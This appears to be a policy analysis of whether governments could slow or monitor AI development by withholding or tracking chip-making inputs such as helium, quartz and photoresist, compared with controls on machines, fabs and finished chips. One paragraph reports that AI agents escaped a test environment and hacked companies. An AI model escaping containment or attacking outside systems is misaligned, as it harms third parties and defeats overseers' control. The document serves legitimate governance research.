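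Wang also warned in July that the move to American helium was creating a new concentration risk for Asian chipmakers. The United States has enough helium underground for about a century at its current rate of production, but Cailian Press reports that most American helium comes from a single plant in Wyoming, a state that produces about 20 percent of the world's supply. An accident at that plant while Qatar's exports are still restricted would remove much of the helium that Asian fabs turned to in 2026.

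The US government could also restrict helium exports. Quinn-Barabanov thinks the government has strong reasons not to, because American companies need the chips that Asian fabs make. A general restriction would have little effect on AI at first, since laboratories and balloon sellers would again lose their helium before the fabs did.

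## Could withholding or tracking inputs slow or monitor AI?

Researchers and AI company employees have proposed several ways to govern AI through the hardware it runs on. Most of these proposals would control AI chips, the fabs that make them or the lithography machines inside the fabs. A few also mention chip materials, usually without naming specific ones.

A government could withhold an input to keep one country or company from making AI chips, or to slow AI development everywhere. It could also track purchases of the input to find a secret fab. Targeting one country or company requires a seller to single out a buyer, which a general slowdown doesn't. Tracking works only while deliveries continue.

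### Which inputs the proposals name

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published an early map of the chip supply chain, *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), in which Khan, Mann and Peterson rated the United States and China on each part. They call an item a chokepoint if advanced chipmaking requires it and only the United States and its allies produce it. Their list of fab materials includes wafers, photoresists, photomasks, polishing slurries and pads, deposition materials, gases and wet chemicals. They single out photoresist as a weakness for China, but rate China as strong in raw materials. According to Khan, a companion policy brief recommends that the United States keep its advantage in chips and use it to promote beneficial uses of technologies such as AI.

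Two studies consider how to check whether countries obey an international agreement on AI. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that AI chips record occasional snapshots of the models they are training. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the developer's account of its training runs. The method fails if a country owns chips that inspectors don't know about, so Shavit also proposes a directory of chip owners and a way to detect new fabs. The paper suggests detecting fabs by monitoring the supply of lithography equipment, but doesn't mention monitoring materials. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, would also look for undeclared purchases of "chip manufacturing materials", but doesn't say which ones.

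*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) repeats Baker's suggestion in a footnote about "ghost chips", which a fab might make without registering them. The paper's policy proposals concern finished chips and the data centres that use them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require international monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators. Article VI also covers "key inputs to chip production", but the accompanying notes give only one example, EUV lithography machines.

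Calls to slow AI development became more prominent in July 2026, after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week after the disclosure, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). More than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

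Frontier AI developers' request for international coordination names no chip, machine or material. It also doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. In response, IFP, an American think tank, recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

American officials have studied upstream materials mainly as a supply risk. In a survey by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), chip companies said they were significantly concerned about domestic sources of wafers, gases and wet chemicals. The gases they mentioned most often included helium and neon.

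### How the four properties weaken upstream

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because of four properties. It is detectable, because a large AI data centre fills an industrial building and uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure how many operations they perform each second. Its supply chain is concentrated, because TSMC makes most advanced AI chips with machines that only ASML produces.

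AI activity quickly becomes harder to detect further up the supply chain. A cylinder of neon draws no power and looks the same whether it is going to a phone-chip line or an AI-chip line. Satellite images can show the quartz mines at Spruce Pine, but not which wafers the quartz will help make. Large transformers are an exception, though the buyer may be a utility rather than a data center operator.

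A seller also can't control who uses a material once it has been delivered. A gas company can only refuse future deliveries, and a trader may resell gas already delivered, whereas a cloud company can disconnect a customer from its chips at any time.

Officials can easily weigh a material, but they can't infer from its weight how much AI computing power it represents. With a recycling system like SK Hynix's, the same neon purchases can support almost 3.7 times as much production. Purchase records also don't show how a fab divided the gas between phone chips and AI chips.

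Of the traits that make AI chips easier to control, supplier concentration carries over best to upstream inputs, some of which have fewer suppliers than sensitive nuclear equipment. Sastry and colleagues note that each dual-use product covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that restricts nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. By comparison, one company, Ajinomoto, makes almost all build-up film.

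The ratings below apply the four properties to several inputs.

| Item | Detectable | Excludable after delivery | Quantifiable as AI computing power | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerator | Yes, in large clusters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EUV machine | Yes | Partly, by refusing parts and service | Roughly | Yes, one maker |
| Finished AI substrate | Through sales records | No | Yes, one per package | Partly, several makers |
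| EUV photoresist | Through sales records | No | Roughly | Yes, mostly Japanese companies |
| Build-up film and T-glass | Through sales records | No | Poorly | Yes, one main maker each |
| Crucible quartz | Only at the mine | No | No | Yes, two main companies |
| Neon and helium | Only at large plants | No | No | Partly |

### Denying inputs to one country or company

Because fabs serve many customers, withholding fab materials makes more sense against a country with its own fabs, which in practice means China, than against one AI developer.

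The most concentrated input isn't always the best one to withhold. Against China, ArF photoresist would be a better choice than EUV photoresist, which Chinese fabs can't use. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* makes the general point that some chokepoints matter more strategically than others.

Even a successful cut-off would slow only Chinese developers. That may satisfy a government that mainly wants to stay ahead of China, but it would do little to address concerns about what American companies are building. Sastry and colleagues warn that slowing down may be ineffective when rivals keep going.

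### Limiting AI development everywhere

Governments could slow all AI developers by setting a yearly quota on AI chip production, an option Sastry and colleagues discuss without endorsing. A quota would raise prices, hurt users who already struggle to afford computing power and discourage companies from building fabs. If governments later lifted it, production might take years to recover. As an alternative, Sastry and colleagues describe a reserve that would buy most new AI chips at market prices and release them gradually. MIRI's draft treaty would let its executive council cap annual production at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest growth.

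These measures all apply to finished chips. A limit on a material would be much less precise. If officials halved a fab's neon deliveries, the fab could keep running at full output by recycling as much of its neon as SK Hynix does. A cut too deep for recycling to offset would hurt makers of every kind of chip.

### When a quartz cut-off would reach AI

The table shows how long new AI servers would keep arriving if all deliveries of crucible-grade quartz stopped on 1 January 2027 and nobody found a replacement. The three-month quartz stock is based on Everstream's estimate of when strain would begin after Hurricane Helene. The other durations are assumptions.

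| Stage | Assumed duration in months | Months since the cut-off when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Crystal growers use up their quartz and crucibles | 3 | 3 |
| Wafer makers slice and polish the last crystals | 2 | 5 |
| Fabs use up their stored wafers | 2 | 7 |
| Fabs finish the last processors and memory | 4 | 11 |
| Packaging plants assemble and test the last accelerators | 2 | 13 |
| Data centres install the last servers | 2 | 15 |

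The last new servers would start running around 1 April 2028. AI companies could probably keep adding servers for longer, because fabs would give the remaining wafers to their most profitable customers. If AI chips normally used a tenth of all wafers and fabs saved the two-month stock for them, the stock would last 20 months and new servers would keep arriving for 33 months. Fabs could not use the whole stock for AI chips, because different chips need different wafers, but using even part of it this way would delay the effect on AI.

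Installed chips would keep working after the cut-off. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power at the cut-off and adds 5 units a month, after retirements, until the last servers arrive 15 months later. It would then have 175 units. If a fifth of those wore out over the next year, 140 would remain, 40 percent more than at the start.

Better algorithms would also make each chip more useful. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train an AI system to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, reaching the same level would take about a quarter as many operations after 15 months. This is one reason the draft treaty restricts AI research as well as hardware.

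A 15-month delay matters less for a treaty meant to last decades than for a threat meant to change a rival's policy. But the delay gives wafer makers time to qualify synthetic silica or quartz from other deposits, and a treaty body would then have to control those sources too.

### Who goes short of a shared gas

Suppose the supply of a gas with many uses falls by 30 percent. The table gives invented figures for each group's normal use and the highest price it would pay. Normal use totals 100 units, so 70 remain.

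| User | Normal use | Highest acceptable price, as a multiple of normal | Supply if the highest bidders buy first | Supply if AI chips get none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 2 | 1,000 | 2 | 0 |
| Other chips | 23 | 100 | 23 | 23 |
| Hospital scanners | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Other industry | 25 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Research laboratories | 10 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Welding and balloons | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

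In an open market, the price of helium rises to three to five times its normal level. Laboratories, welders and balloon sellers stop buying, while AI chipmakers lose none of their supply. Chipmakers similarly outbid other helium users in 2026.

AI chips would begin to lose supply only after a cut of more than 98 percent. In general, if AI chips account for a share s of normal use and can outbid everyone else, a cut reaches them only when it exceeds

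1 − s

Specialised inputs offer more control over AI because AI hardware uses a larger share of their supply. Palliser Capital expects AI servers and other high-end computing to take 55 percent of build-up film sales in fiscal 2027. At that share, a cut of more than 45 percent would reach them even if every other buyer went without.

A government could overrule the market and give AI chips none of the gas, as in the last column. This would free only 2 units for laboratories because AI chips use so little, and most of the shortage would remain.

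Cutting every industry's supply by 30 percent wouldn't be enough either. Chipmakers would get 17.5 units instead of 25, but they could still use 2 of them for AI chips and make fewer phone chips. To prevent that, officials would have to control what each fab produces, and if they can do that, they don't need to control the gas.

### Tracking purchases to find a hidden fab

Tracking inputs could give inspectors useful information without interrupting anyone's supply. Baker illustrates how tracking might work as one layer of a larger system, but does not propose that system as policy. At a declared fab, inspectors could fit instruments to the machines and compare material purchases with reported production. To find an undeclared fab, they could study satellite images, monitor fab suppliers' sales, and inspect suspicious sites.

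The comparison at a declared fab amounts to a simple balance:

unexplained use = purchases + stock used − (reported wafers × normal use per wafer)

A large positive result could mean the fab is making more wafers than it reports or passing material to a secret plant, though a small one could come from ordinary waste.

A hidden fab that processed 1,000 wafers a month and got 30 usable processor dies from each would make 360,000 dies a year, enough for thousands of clusters above the draft treaty's threshold. At the industry's average rates, it would need about 4,600 cubic metres of helium a year, and making its wafers would take 720 kilograms of crucible quartz. Each amount is about 0.01 percent of the chip industry's use. If a declared fab making 100,000 wafers a month secretly supplied the hidden one with helium, its apparent use per wafer would rise by 1 percent.

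Lithography equipment is easier to track. A hidden fab making advanced chips with EUV would need at least one EUV machine, which ASML would have to deliver and service.

Materials with few other uses are the most likely to reveal a hidden fab. Advanced photoresist spoils, so the fab would have to keep ordering it. A substrate maker could notice an unfamiliar customer ordering substrates for very large packages. But a government hiding a fab would prefer domestic suppliers and could require them to keep its purchases secret.

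The nuclear record suggests that purchase data alone would not be enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) originally worked under agreements that required countries to declare most nuclear facilities but not uranium mines or mills. Baker reports that major uranium producers had opposed safeguards on mining. Under those agreements, the agency missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, and purchases South Korea made abroad for a weapons programme.

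After the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme, many countries accepted stronger agreements that cover mines and makers of uranium-enrichment equipment. But the IAEA still relies heavily on intelligence agencies. Baker finds that tips from these agencies were the main reason it investigated in three of the four countries where it examined facilities that turned out to be undeclared. Sales records for photoresist or substrates would probably be most useful to agencies that already suspected a particular site.

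### The case for using inputs

One argument for input controls is that the United States and its allies together hold many chokepoints. Khan and colleagues estimated that American companies contribute 39 percent of the value of the chip supply chain, and that companies in Japan, Europe, Taiwan and South Korea contribute another 53 percent. CSET told the US Commerce Department that Germany makes all the world's crystal-growing furnaces and that Japan makes more than 90 percent of EUV resist and 96 percent of resist-processing tools.

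Withholding several inputs at once would be much more effective than withholding one. Suppose a country has an even chance of replacing any one input within two years. If it loses four, and success with each is independent, its chance of replacing them all in that time is about 6 percent. The real chance would be higher, since a country that can replace one input can often replace others, but withholding several would still be more effective.

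Joint action also gives more governments a chance to refuse, as Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act's equipment controls shows. Khan and colleagues' figures group companies by the country of their headquarters, but a government has less control over a plant that one of its companies runs abroad.

Withholding inputs specific to advanced chips would harm hospitals and laboratories less than cutting the helium supply would. It would still affect many products other than AI hardware, because fabs also use EUV photoresist to make phone and PC processors.

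Controlling materials also has a precedent. MIRI's draft treaty cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which regulates listed precursors as well as the weapons, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material and of equipment for processing it. However, the draft has no comparable list of chip materials. It would start monitoring at the fabrication of processors and memory, and extend it upstream mainly to lithography machines.

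Tracking inputs without withholding them is the most promising option, because it does not deprive honest buyers of supplies and it uses records that suppliers already keep. Tracking could begin with a few specialised products and expand if it proved useful. Baker notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems also started small.

### The case against using inputs

The most serious objection to withholding a general-purpose input is that it would harm people who have nothing to do with AI. Licences for individual buyers could reduce that harm, but not when the buyer is a fab that makes many products.

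Buyers can also prepare for a cut-off by stockpiling. Sastry and colleagues cite reports that China accumulated chipmaking equipment and materials in anticipation of new controls. Stockpiling works well for quartz but badly for photoresist, which spoils, so a government would have to restrict an input that spoils or that fabs use in very large amounts. Restricting it would also show other buyers where they were vulnerable.

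Controls encourage buyers to find substitutes. Sastry and colleagues warn that American restrictions give other countries a reason to build an advanced chip supply chain without American parts. They also report the counterargument that China was already working towards independence long before the controls of October 2022. These can both be true, because even if a country already wanted domestic suppliers, a cut-off gives those suppliers customers who previously had no reason to risk buying from them.

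If the United States and its allies withhold materials such as quartz or chemicals, they risk retaliation in the part of the supply chain where China can do the most damage. Restricting only machines could reduce this risk, but China has already responded to such controls with restrictions on minerals.

Denying inputs also makes them harder to track. A fab that expects its supplier to report it or cut it off has good reason to buy through intermediaries, understate its needs and switch to domestic products. An agreement that guaranteed supplies to countries that accepted monitoring might persuade more of them to report honestly. MIRI's draft treaty uses this approach for chips, with a presumption that members may buy them and outsiders may not.

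A photoresist maker's sales records reveal its customers' production plans, so a body that monitored chip inputs would have to earn suppliers' trust before they gave it complete records. Governments negotiating nuclear inspections had a similar worry about industrial espionage. According to an IAEA report that Baker cites, no country had ever shown that inspectors disclosed its confidential information.

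### Control at machines, fabs and finished chips

Governments have better options further down the supply chain. The table compares them, using the assumed production times from the quartz example.

| Where governments intervene | Parties to supervise | Time until new AI servers stop arriving | Effect on installed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crucible quartz | Two main mining companies | 15 months or more | None |
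| Sales of EUV machines | ASML | Years, because existing machines keep working | None |
| New AI wafers at fabs | Fewer than two dozen advanced fabs in 2023 | 8 months | None |
| Sales of finished accelerators | A few chip designers and many resellers | 2 months | None, unless officials can locate or disable them |
| Data centres | About 140 very large sites in 2023, and many smaller ones | Immediate | Operators can disconnect them |

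Controls on lithography machines take effect slowly but last a long time. MIRI's draft treaty would therefore restrict sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips. An AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a machine can produce chips for many years. A country could join the treaty, buy the machines, build a supply chain and then withdraw.

At a fab, officials can distinguish AI chips from most other products. According to the notes to the draft treaty, the distinguishing features include large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. By their estimate, only two or three plants support the TSMC process used for most AI chips. Limiting AI wafers at those plants would not affect phone and car chips, whereas limiting neon or helium would.

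Finished chips allow the most selective control. A supporter of the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, told a House hearing in June 2025 that it would require location checks on advanced AI chips and make American companies report diversions (U.S. Congress, 2025). The AI researcher David Krueger suggested to Canadian parliamentarians that officials track chips in case they need to recall them (openparliament.ca). In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said the most significant controllable factor in China's ability to catch up was access to advanced chips and the tools to make them.

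Chip controls also have gaps, because accelerators can be smuggled and millions of them are already in use. MIRI's draft would give countries 120 days to find and declare their clusters. It predicts that clusters of 100,000 accelerators would be easy to find, but that those with fewer than 100 could be very hard to find. According to the draft, the security features on current chips are too weak for remote monitoring, so inspectors would have to visit the clusters.

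Tracking materials could become more useful if control over machines failed. If a country learned to build its own advanced lithography machines, ASML's sales records would no longer reveal the country's new fabs. Sales of photoresist and large substrates might still reveal them, as long as the country had to buy these materials abroad.
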